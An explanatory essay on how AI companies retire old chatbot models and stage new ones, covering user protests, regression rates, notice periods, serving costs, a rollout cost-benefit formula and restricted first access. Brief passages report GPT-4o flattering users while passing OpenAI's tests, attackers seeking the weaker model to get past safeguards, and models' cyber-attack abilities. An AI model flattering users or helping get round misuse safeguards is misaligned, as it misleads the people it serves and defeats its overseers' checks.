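ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Wu's collection contains 6,270 accounts, about nine for every million users, and Lai's contains 381, about one for every two million. Someone content with GPT-5 had no reason to write #keep4o, so percentages from these posts apply only to the protesters.

But the small number of protesters doesn't show that few people were unhappy. If 1 per cent of users, or 7 million people, badly missed GPT-4o and one in a thousand of those posted about it, there would be 7,000 people posting. The number would be the same if only one user in 10,000, or 70,000 people, missed it and one in ten of those posted.

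OpenAI could learn more from how many subscribers went back to GPT-4o, and Altman said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model. This measure has gaps too, because free users couldn't go back, and some subscribers may have cancelled or never noticed that the model had returned.

This uncertainty matters more for choosing a default model than for deciding whether to keep an old one available. A default should suit most users, and a few thousand angry posts are weak evidence of whether GPT-5 did. Keeping an old model in the menu ties up machines but otherwise doesn't affect most users, so OpenAI could have good reason to keep GPT-4o for a small minority who would lose a great deal without it.

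## How should an old model be withdrawn?

A replacement model can be better on average and still fail at tasks some people relied on the old one for. The higher scores that companies usually cite when they retire a model don't rule this out.

Suppose the old model gets 90 per cent of tasks right and the new one gets 93 per cent. The new model may fail on 3 per cent of tasks that used to work and succeed on 6 per cent that did not:

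93 = 90 − 3 + 6.

Researchers call a change from right to wrong a *negative flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on computer vision, defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all tasks, here 3 per cent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the number of tasks the old model got right, which gives 3/90, or 3.3 per cent.

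The two averages don't determine this rate. Here, negative flips could range from zero, if the new model fails only where the old one did, to 7 per cent of all tasks, if all of its failures are new. If the two models failed independently, the rate would be 6.3 per cent.

Users are also likely to notice the losses more than the gains, because they have built their routines around the tasks the old model does well and given up on the rest. The 3 per cent loss therefore affects work they do, while much of the 6 per cent gain is in tasks they no longer try. If a person relies on 20 tasks and each has an independent 3.3 per cent chance of breaking, the chance that at least one will break is about 49 per cent.

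### How often newer models get worse

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to each of three OpenAI models, 50 times per question, to separate negative flips from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they repeated the procedure with the model labels shuffled at random, they found almost no changes.

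| Update and type of question | Change in average score | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

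The 3.9-point drop shrank to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not care about these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models sometimes failed, so negative flips are probably rarer in everyday tasks that every model handles easily.

The number of negative flips also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge whether a document answers a search query. An upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 had a regression rate of 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how a company adapted its search product to newer models, quotes a likely reason from OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely than its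 predecessors and infers less about what the user wants. A prompt that relied on the old model guessing what the user wanted may therefore need rewriting.

Developers can try to reduce negative flips in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the new model more compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the negative flip rate by about 41 per cent, and across the updates tested the new models mostly kept their gains. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, so a company that retires a model for a small improvement may disrupt more of its users' routines than one that waits for a large improvement. However, the experiments used small open models on fixed tasks, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks people give chatbots.

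Another option is to send risky questions back to the old model. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, the older of two Qwen models correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that could predict these changes from right to wrong, such as low confidence in the new answer, but none worked best for every task and update. The company must also keep the old model running, so this method can ease a transition but not complete it.

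Reversing an upgrade also causes regressions. In the search-relevance tests, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7 per cent, while going back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's correct judgements. If users object months after a switch, the company should usually restore the old model as an option but keep the new one as the default, because by then other people have built routines around it.

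### Notice and overlap

Before a model is retired, users need *notice*, the time between the announcement and the removal, and *overlap*, a period in which they can choose either model. Overlap lets them test the new model before the old one is removed, but without notice they can put off the move until it is suddenly urgent.

| Removal from ChatGPT | Notice | Overlap for paying users |
|---|---|---|
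| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | None |
| GPT-4o, 13 February 2026 | 15 days | About six months with GPT-5 and its successors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 23 December 2026 | About a month | Eleven weeks with GPT-6, about four with GPT-6.2 |

One user in Lai's study of the August 2025 protest called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". By February 2026, subscribers had been able to compare GPT-4o with newer models for half a year. In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o partly because some people needed more time to move creative work to another model. OpenAI argued that it could now retire the model because it had improved the personality of later models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm.

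Even with that overlap, 15 days is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty of notice". A monthly task has only about an even chance of coming up in 15 days. A month's notice should include it once, and three months should include a quarterly task. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 18 November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, a closely related model, from the API on 17 February 2026. Developers therefore had 91 days' notice, and the announcement came ten weeks before OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a date.

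OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users longer. Jin (2026) reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию* on 17 September that OpenAI would retire GPT-5.5 on 14 October, nearly four weeks later. OpenAI's practice of retiring models two generations back also gives users some warning before any announcement, but they can't work out a date from it because OpenAI decides how often to release a model and which releases count as a generation. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so it will have lasted less than six months. A guaranteed minimum lifetime in months would be more useful to someone deciding whether to build a routine on a new model.

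### Reactions in February and November 2026

Some users fought the second removal of GPT-4o by using the model through the API to train imitations of it, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some very attached users might grieve as they would for a friend.

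OpenAI's November announcement that it would withdraw GPT-5.6 drew hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking the company to keep the model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). Some users said that GPT-6 condensed texts too much and lost nuance, and others found GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable for cybersecurity. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* describes users considering cancelling their subscriptions and one who compared the loss to losing a friend. One Reddit user proposed a separate menu for old models, with usage limits or an extra charge if necessary.

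These reports aren't enough to conclude that the longer notice in November calmed people down. Nobody counted the two protests in the same way. A few dozen people can send thousands of messages to a live chat, and "hundreds of posts" is a journalist's estimate. The models were also very different. GPT-4o had been the default for everyone, including people who talked to it about their lives, while OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as a model for demanding work such as programming and research. Even with identical notice, people would probably have missed GPT-4o more.

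Posts are more useful for finding possible regressions than for measuring discontent. OpenAI could test the complaint about condensed texts by giving GPT-5.6 and its replacement the same long documents and checking which details each one keeps. Users of GPT-5.6 needed a comparison with that model, which the scores published with GPT-6.2 do not provide. Unwire.hk reports that GPT-6.2 followed instructions on especially difficult prompts 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for GPT-6. A company that retires a model should publish a comparison between that model and its replacement, including the tasks on which the replacement does worse.

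### Why 0.1 per cent can mislead

OpenAI's other reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The estimate is probably too low, because ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which would average 100 million a day even if each person used it only one day a week.

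The percentage also includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o. If 5 per cent of users had a paid plan, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could select it. Paying users also had to find GPT-4o in a menu, while the newer model was the default. The low figure therefore partly reflects how OpenAI offered the model.

A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. 100,000 users a day could mean 100,000 a week if the same people return every day, or 700,000 if different people come each day. A novelist who uses GPT-4o only on Sundays could depend on it as much as someone who opens it every morning.

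Some of the 0.1 per cent, on the other hand, may have picked GPT-4o out of habit and been happy with its successor. OpenAI could have learned more from the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o at least once a month, and from how many of them had tried the new model and gone back. OpenAI would still have to ask users how much each of them would lose, because neither number measures that.

### Business plans and the API

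Business customers usually get more time. Companies and universities could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, the assistants they had built in ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was seven weeks longer than ordinary users had. Administrators can also turn on some older models for a limited transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. However, that page still lists GPT-4o as available while also describing it as retired.

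API customers can keep a model far longer than ChatGPT users. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027. The API also lets developers use a *fixed version*, a dated copy such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, until OpenAI shuts it down. Each developer can therefore stage the rollout of the replacement on its own schedule and roll back to the old version if needed. The servers and software around a fixed version can still change, so faults like Anthropic's in August 2025 can still affect it.

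Some developers use an *alias* instead, a name that the company can point to a newer version. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that move automatically to the latest stable version. Aliases save work, but a developer who relies on one has the model replaced all at once, on Google's schedule.

The three companies publish different rules for retiring API models:

| Company | Minimum notice | Dates published before a retirement is announced |
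|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants and image models, possibly two weeks for previews | None |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Earliest possible date, usually a year after release |
| Google | Advance notice of no stated length | Earliest possible date for some models |

OpenAI's minimum notice period is six months, but it allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. On 14 October, however, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, which is only three months' notice. OpenAI had already published the six-month rule by August, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum of a shutdown "without required notice". The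 thread had 200 views and no replies by mid-November, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. A minimum notice period is of limited use for planning if the company can quietly halve it.

Anthropic gave six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has scheduled since December 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. Its earliest possible retirement dates partly make up for the shorter notice. Developers who adopted Opus 5.5 when it came out in September 2026 knew at once that they could use it for at least a year. A model may also remain available after its earliest date. Haiku 4.5 could have been retired from 15 October 2026 but was still fully supported in early December.

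Google's earliest shutdown dates work similarly, and *Gemini deprecations* says Google will give an exact date later. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, had an earliest shutdown date of 16 October 2026. But in autumn 2026, Google told developers to move away from one of its image models without giving a shutdown date.

Longer support in the API does not help people who use only the app. Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the menu of Anthropic's chatbot on 15 May 2026, according to *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, a post by Hong, an individual developer. It stayed in the API until 30 November, six and a half months later.

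### What happens on the day of removal

A program that still calls a retired Claude model gets an error, which can affect people who never chose the model. Make, a service for connecting apps into automatic workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. When a model is retired from ChatGPT, old conversations continue with a newer one.

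Requests to a withdrawn model can return an error, which is disruptive but easy to notice, or go automatically to a new model, which avoids the interruption but may hide a regression. For a program that calculates invoices, an error is usually safer than a wrong amount. For a conversation, continuing with the new model makes more sense, provided the user can see that the model has changed.

Many developers stop using a model long before it is withdrawn. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports a November 2026 finding by Vercel, which sells a gateway to models from many companies, that use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch and then halved about every six weeks. If that rate held, about 5 per cent of the peak would remain after six months. But Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and Vercel benefits when people want to switch. Its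 figures also show that about 20 per cent of teams still used Haiku 4.5, which was a year old. The report is decent evidence that many developers switch by choice, but it doesn't show that the rest could switch without trouble.

### Keeping a retired model

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make old models publicly available again someday. It says that retirement, besides being a loss to users, stops researchers from repeating or extending studies of the model and may carry risks for safety and for the model's own welfare, if models have any. Preserving the weights prevents a permanent loss, but it doesn't help users who need the model soon after it is retired.

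Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends that those users compare the old and new models side by side as soon as the company announces a retirement. They can also ask Claude to review conversations they liked and write instructions that would make a new model behave similarly. Anthropic admits that this approach has limits. Instructions can reproduce a tone more easily than an ability the new model lacks.

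OpenAI already offers some developers continued access after a shutdown if they arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. The Reddit proposal for a paid menu of old models would give individual subscribers something similar. It would help a writer who needs three more months to finish a book, but it would also keep GPT-4o available to people whose dependence on it was one of OpenAI's concerns.

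Companies can also withdraw a model in stages. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retirement, which keeps new users from depending on it while existing users finish moving. A chatbot company could do the same and message every account that chose the old model in the past three months. It could ask these users which tasks the old model still does better, then test the replacement on those tasks while there is still time to improve it or postpone the removal.

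## What do staging and delay cost, and when is one switch better?

Control groups, soak periods and overlap all require a company to run an old model beside a new one. That takes machines and staff time, and many users go without the improvement until the staged rollout ends. A company can avoid much of this by switching everyone at once. It can still reduce the risk by running offline tests and a shadow test first, and by keeping the old model ready to restore.

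### The case for one switch

After a single switch, the company has one model to test, document and support. When a user reports a bad answer, support staff know which model wrote it. A teacher who plans a lesson around the chatbot knows that every pupil will get the same model. Honest reports from users are also less likely to contradict each other, as those from Claude Code's users did in spring 2026.

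A single switch also treats users equally. In a staged rollout, two subscribers who pay the same price may get medical answers of different quality for a week. If the company picks the first group at random, everyone at least has the same chance of going first. If it always starts with paying users, non-paying users get every improvement and every new fault last, so whether they lose overall depends on how often the new models turn out to be better.

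The evidence for staging comes mostly from software other than AI models. Sadeghian and colleagues note that research on canary releases mainly concerns ordinary programs, which companies judge by engagement or system measures. There is little formal work on how well canary methods apply to models whose incoming data keep changing.

### Why two models need more machines

The chips that run a model must hold its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, in their memory. A model with 13 billion weights needs at least 26 gigabytes however few people use it, according to *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025). Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes and each conversation in progress uses another gigabyte. The chip has room for 54 conversations if it holds one such model, but only 28 if it holds two, because their weights take up 52 gigabytes.

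The company can give each model its own chips, but running two models is still less efficient than running one. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) identifies this memory access, rather than calculation, as the bottleneck when its model writes answers. If 40 people are using the same model, their requests can be batched so that a single pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. Requests for different models can't share a batch (Xiang, Li and colleagues, *Aegaeon*, 2025), so if 20 people use the old model and 20 the new one, the same 40 tokens take two passes. A very large service can split its users in half and still fill the batches for each model, so this loss matters most in small stages.

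Each model also needs spare capacity for its own busiest hours. Suppose a company gives the new model to Asia and keeps the old one in America. Asian users need 60 servers in their evening, when American users need 40, and half a day later the numbers reverse. If everyone uses the same model, 100 servers are enough. If each region uses a different model, the company needs 120, 60 for each model, unless it reloads 20 servers with the other model's weights twice a day. Dividing users at random avoids most of the need for extra servers, because both groups then have the same busy hours.

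A very small stage also requires a minimum number of chips. The smallest unit DeepSeek used to generate V3's answers had 320, so a canary group of a few thousand people would have tied up all of them. Other set-ups need fewer. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a copy of DeepSeek's system that came close to its reported performance with 96 chips. The default set-up in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running a related model of the same size, uses eight. Setting aside even 320 chips would hardly affect a service with a billion weekly users, but it might strain a small company.

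The waste can be large when many models each have their own chips. Xiang and colleagues report that the less popular models on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace received 1.35 per cent of requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of the chips, about 16 times as many chips per request as the popular models used. A chatbot in the middle of a rollout should waste far less, because it has two busy models instead of hundreds of rarely used ones. Companies can also reduce waste by sharing chips between models. Alibaba's new system switches a chip between models while answers are still in progress, and it cut the number of chips for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213.

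Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A staged rollout splits the same traffic between two models, so the company pays twice only for what each model needs regardless of traffic, such as a minimum set of servers, spare capacity and a round of tests.

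A single switch also requires some duplicate capacity. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes how Pinterest loads a new model beside the old one and leaves it inactive until the transition begins. A chatbot company moving everybody in the same minute would need a complete set of servers for each model, or 200 servers instead of 100 in the example above. A gradual rollout needs far fewer because the company can convert servers as users move. A single switch saves capacity mainly by shortening the time both models run.

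### Two sets of safeguards and prompts

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat tab but left the July version running in Work and Codex. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the new versions, shows why each model needs its own checks. OpenAI fits its safeguards against biological and cyber misuse to each model's abilities. In simulated attacks on computer networks, Sol succeeded at least once in 10 of 12 scenarios, and the smaller Luna in 8 of 13. Safeguards that are strong enough for Luna might therefore be too weak for Sol.

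Sol also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on difficult prompts that tested for forbidden sexual content. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to keep such content from reaching users. When two models run side by side and someone finds a new way around the safeguards, staff have to check and perhaps repair both. An attacker needs access only to the weaker model, and may be able to find it by opening several accounts.

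Prompts cause similar work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that well-meant additions to a prompt had opposite effects on different skills, such as following a strict format and citing sources. A company that edits its system prompt during a rollout therefore has to test the edit on both the old and new models, and may end up with a different prompt for each. Closely related models require less extra work. For example, OpenAI reused the misuse safeguards it had developed for the July versions with the August ones.

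### The harm of waiting

The August update also shows what users can lose by waiting. OpenAI reported that, on finance, medicine and law prompts that called for factual detail, Luna gave about 62 per cent fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave 68 per cent fewer. Sol became available to Plus and Pro subscribers that day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* reported that Free and Go users would move to Luna within the week.

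These are OpenAI's own figures, and another language model with web access graded the responses. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts and warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. On two other sets of prompts, one typical of fact-heavy conversations and one from conversations where users had reported errors, Luna improved by only about 30 per cent. Sol improved by roughly 60 per cent on all three sets.

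Even the smaller improvement matters at ChatGPT's size. Suppose people ask 50 million important factual questions a week and the old model gets 4 per cent of them wrong, or two million. If a model like Luna gives 62 per cent fewer wrong answers, holding it at 1 per cent of users for a week leaves the other 99 per cent with about 1.2 million wrong answers that it would have avoided. If it gives 30 per cent fewer, the number is about 600,000. These errors won't make the news, because the old model made just as many the week before, so a company that worries mainly about blame will tend to wait too long.

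With every staged update, some users have to wait for the improvements. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on OpenAI's health tests when it arrived in May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If a company improves its model every three months and spends two weeks on each rollout, the last users to be switched are a version behind about 15 per cent of the time.

But the August update also had a possible fault. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7 per cent of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages kept to the rules, against 90.1 per cent of Sol's, so the share that broke them tripled. OpenAI had also tested the new model on real users and saw no increase in bad answers on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the update and promised to investigate why the two results differed. The test on real users is somewhat reassuring,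 but conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small test could miss a real increase. Waiting for better evidence would have kept the less accurate model in use.

### Weighing a fault against a delay

A simple formula can show what such a decision depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It compares a single switch with a rollout that has one small stage before full release. Harm and benefit are counted per user, relative to the old model.

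| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the new model has a serious fault | 5% |
| H | Harm the fault does per day | Compared with B |
| d | Chance that the stage reveals the fault | Varies |
| D | Days the fault lasts after full release | 3 |
| s | Share of users in the stage | 1% |
| T | Length of the stage in days | Varies |
| B | Daily benefit of a sound new model | Compared with H |
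| C | Extra cost of staging | 0 |

With a single switch, a faulty model harms everyone for D days, so the total is H·D. With a stage, it harms the share s for T days and then, if nobody has noticed, everyone for D days. That comes to s·H·T + (1 − d)·H·D. Staging therefore saves H·(d·D − s·T) when there is a fault. When the model is sound, staging withholds the benefit B from the share 1 − s for T days. Weighting each case by its probability, staging pays when

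q·H·(d·D − s·T) > (1 − q)·B·(1 − s)·T + C.

| Length of the stage | Chance that it reveals the fault | H must exceed B by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 45 |
| 1 day | 100% | 6 |
| 1 day | 50% | 13 |
| Any | 0% | Staging never pays |

The seven-day stage does badly because a sound model is 19 times as likely as a faulty one, and each extra day keeps a sound model from almost everybody. A stage can prevent at most three days of harm, however long it lasts, but a longer one can still be worthwhile if it makes detection more likely. Suppose each day has an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The first day is worthwhile if the fault does 13 times as much harm as the improvement does good, but adding a second day requires a factor of about 25, and a third about 52. These figures don't apply to a fault that appears only after a week of use, because it can't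 be detected in the first six days.

Factors of this size are easier to reach than they look, because fixing an occasional small error may be worth very little per day, while bad medical advice can do enormous damage. But H is an average over all users, so if a fault harms only one person in a thousand, the harm to that person has to be about 45,000 times the average daily benefit to justify the seven-day stage.

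If faults last 14 days after full release instead of three, the factor for a seven-day stage falls from 45 to about 9. A long stage may still not be worthwhile for faults that are hard to notice, because d would also be low. If a whole user base takes two weeks to notice a fault, 1 per cent of it will probably not notice in one week. Good offline tests weaken the case for staging. If they reduce the chance of a serious fault to 1 per cent, even a perfect one-day stage needs a factor of about 33.

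One switch is therefore better when the improvement is large and well measured, when a stage is unlikely to reveal the faults the company fears, or when the model being replaced is doing harm. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o was flattering people, a slow, staged return to the earlier version would have prolonged the problem. OpenAI already knew how that version behaved, so it had little to learn from a stage.

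### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that harm stops when the fault does. But a company can't undo an injury or take back a private conversation that it showed to a stranger, even after it fixes the fault. For harm of this kind, the company should count the lasting damage in H, or set a limit on the harm that applies however large the benefit.

The formula also leaves out trust, and one widely known failure may make people doubt many later updates. Competition favors a faster rollout, because users may leave for a better chatbot while the company waits. Their leaving can seriously hurt the company but hardly affects the users, who get the better chatbot either way. A company and its users can therefore reach different answers with the same formula.

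The formula also leaves out false alarms. If one sound model in ten sets off an alarm and waits a further 14 days, the average delay is the same as if every stage were 1.4 days longer. The value of d also has to include the chance that somebody acts on the warning. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

Most real rollouts also grow in several steps. If a model stays at 1 per cent of users for seven days, the average user loses 6.9 days of benefit. Spending the week with one day at 1 per cent, two at 10 and four at 50 reduces that loss to 4.8 days, but exposes more users to any fault. If nobody notices the fault that week, the faster schedule does as much harm as 2.2 days of full release, compared with 0.07 days for the slower one.

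Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that LinkedIn's rollouts used to average four stages of about six days each, with teams waiting as long at 5 per cent of users as at 50. Waiting that long at small stages often slowed a rollout without making it safer. If a change reduces revenue by 1 per cent, two weeks at 10 per cent of users loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full release, and at LinkedIn that group was still too small to detect the loss. Two days at 50 per cent loses as much as one day at full release and was enough to detect it. They recommend using small stages only to look for serious damage, moving on quickly, and then spending at least a week at 50 per cent, where the comparison between users with and without the change is most precise.

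A company can also use the results so far to decide how fast to expand a rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a method in which the company sets a budget for the total harm the rollout may do and a small acceptable chance of exceeding it. After each stage, an algorithm calculates how large the next one can be within those limits. Suppose the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a budget of 10,000 extra bad answers. If the data so far leave a 5 per cent chance that the model gives more than one extra bad answer per 100 users, the next stage can include a million people. If better data lower that figure to one per 1,000 users, it can include nearly ten million, depending on how much of the budget the company has already used. The method works only for harm the company can measure, so it would have sped up the rollout of the flattering GPT-4o,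 which did well on every measure in OpenAI's test.

*Test & Roll* (2018) treats the same problem as a trade-off between learning and earning. A larger test leads to a better decision but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it. For a chatbot with a billion users, the test group is such a small share that its size hardly matters, and nearly all the loss from testing comes from the time it takes.

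### Rollback instead of a stage

A company that can reverse a release quickly has less need to stage it, because fast rollback reduces D in the formula. If a fault lasts six hours after full release, a perfect one-day stage is worthwhile only when the fault is about 78 times as harmful as the improvement is good. For a fault that lasts three days, the threshold is 6 times.

But D includes the time it takes to notice the fault. OpenAI took two days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o, then around 24 hours to roll it back. An instant rollback would have cut D only from three days to two, raising the factor from 6 to about 9. Faster detection would have helped more. For a fault like Claude Code's forgetfulness, which took weeks to trace, a fast rollback is little use until somebody knows what to reverse.

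The fastest method is a *blue-green deployment*, in which the company keeps two identical environments and sends all traffic to one. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a team can then return to the old model instantly. Keeping both environments requires the duplicate capacity that a single switch was supposed to save. A company might accept the expense for a few days, but it will soon want the machines back for other work.

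Keeping the old weights in storage is much cheaper, but the chips then have to load them before they can answer anyone. *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) measured this delay on a small group of chips that served several models. When all the models fitted in memory, the first token of an answer arrived within about 0.2 seconds. When they didn't, the wait was much longer, and most of it was spent loading. A company that rolls back a large service has to reload thousands of chips while people are using them. Alenezi points out that it also needs a record of everything that depended on the old model, such as search indexes.

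Sending only risky requests back to the old model has limited benefit. When Sheng and Lu did this with the 10 per cent of test questions that looked riskiest, they fixed some regressions but lost some answers that only the newer model got right. Only one of the examples they highlight, a coding test, showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

A short stage with fast rollback is a reasonable compromise for many changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving a new prompt to 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if the measures fall. With the example's other numbers and perfect detection, this stage is worth the delay if the fault would be at least about 6 to 12 times as harmful as the improvement is good, and a serious fault could easily be that harmful.

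Rollback is least effective against misuse. If someone gets instructions for an attack from a new model, the company can withdraw the model within minutes, but that person still has the instructions.

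## Does giving a model to selected organisations first do the same work?

Because rollback does little against misuse, a company worried about misuse has to decide beforehand who may use the model. *Restricted first access* means giving a model first to chosen organisations or vetted users, for reasons of trust or security. It is meant to keep a dangerous ability from likely attackers, while a percentage rollout limits how many people a fault can reach. Restricted access can also give defenders time to repair their software, or satisfy a government that wants to examine the model before public release.

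The chosen users' experience is a poor guide to the public's. They use the model for technical tasks, as people do with coding assistants, so it has few chances to flatter them or give them bad personal advice, however many of them take part.

The number of organisations can also matter more than the number of people in them. Colleagues share software and tasks, so a fault that depends on either tends to affect all of them or none. If a fault would appear in 5 per cent of organisations, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. But if the developer picks 20 technology companies and the fault affects only hospitals, it won't appear however long the stage lasts.

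### GPT-2, released in growing sizes

In 2019, OpenAI used the term "staged release" for publishing larger and larger versions of a model, rather than giving one model to more and more users. The model, GPT-2, continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest in February, with 124 million weights, to the largest in November, with 1.5 billion. Anyone could download each version. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to produce spam and fake news, and wanted time to look for misuse of the smaller ones.

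In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. During the delay, researchers had studied how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it, which supporters could count as a benefit of waiting. Sceptics could answer that the model might never have been very dangerous, in which case the delay prevented little. OpenAI also only partly controlled the length of the delay, because two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

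OpenAI couldn't withdraw any size of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. The companies that released the restricted models of 2026 kept the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners controlled, so they could still close an account or end access for everyone.

### Are good safeguards enough?

It is reasonable to argue that a developer with good safeguards hardly needs restricted first access. Such a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities before release, leaves a margin in case the tests missed something, makes the model's refusals difficult to bypass, and watches for misuse. Restricted first access also adds little if the new model is barely better than those already available, because withholding it denies attackers almost nothing.

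The argument depends on developers doing these things well. A developer that is bad at finding dangerous abilities has more reason to start with a few users it can watch closely. Broader testing may also reveal a weakness that the developer's team missed. The case for staged rollout is strongest for downloadable weights, because the developer can't repair safeguards on copies it no longer controls.

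Safeguards and restricted access can also reinforce each other. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and each has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of defeating its safeguards. At full release, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent, but if only five of them are in the first group, the chance is about 1 per cent.

It is now harder to argue that new models are only slightly more dangerous than old ones, at least in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. Even perfect safeguards on Astra would not fix those flaws, and another company's model could find them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many companies would have models as capable as its own restricted one within 6 to 12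 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders can therefore benefit from a head start even if the first developer's safeguards work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Four of the main releases of 2026 began with selected users.

| Model | First access | First group | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more, announced 2 June |
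| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Reportedly 20 partners | The public, 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Paying users, promised within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted security teams | Paying users, two weeks later |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. Fortune (2026) reported that nine large companies, including Apple, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, could use it for defensive work, along with roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

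By 2 June, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is about 200 per organisation in eight weeks, or 25 a week. An organisation that could check and repair ten a week would have 120 left after eight weeks and need another twelve weeks to clear them, even if the model found nothing new. Anthropic says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws.

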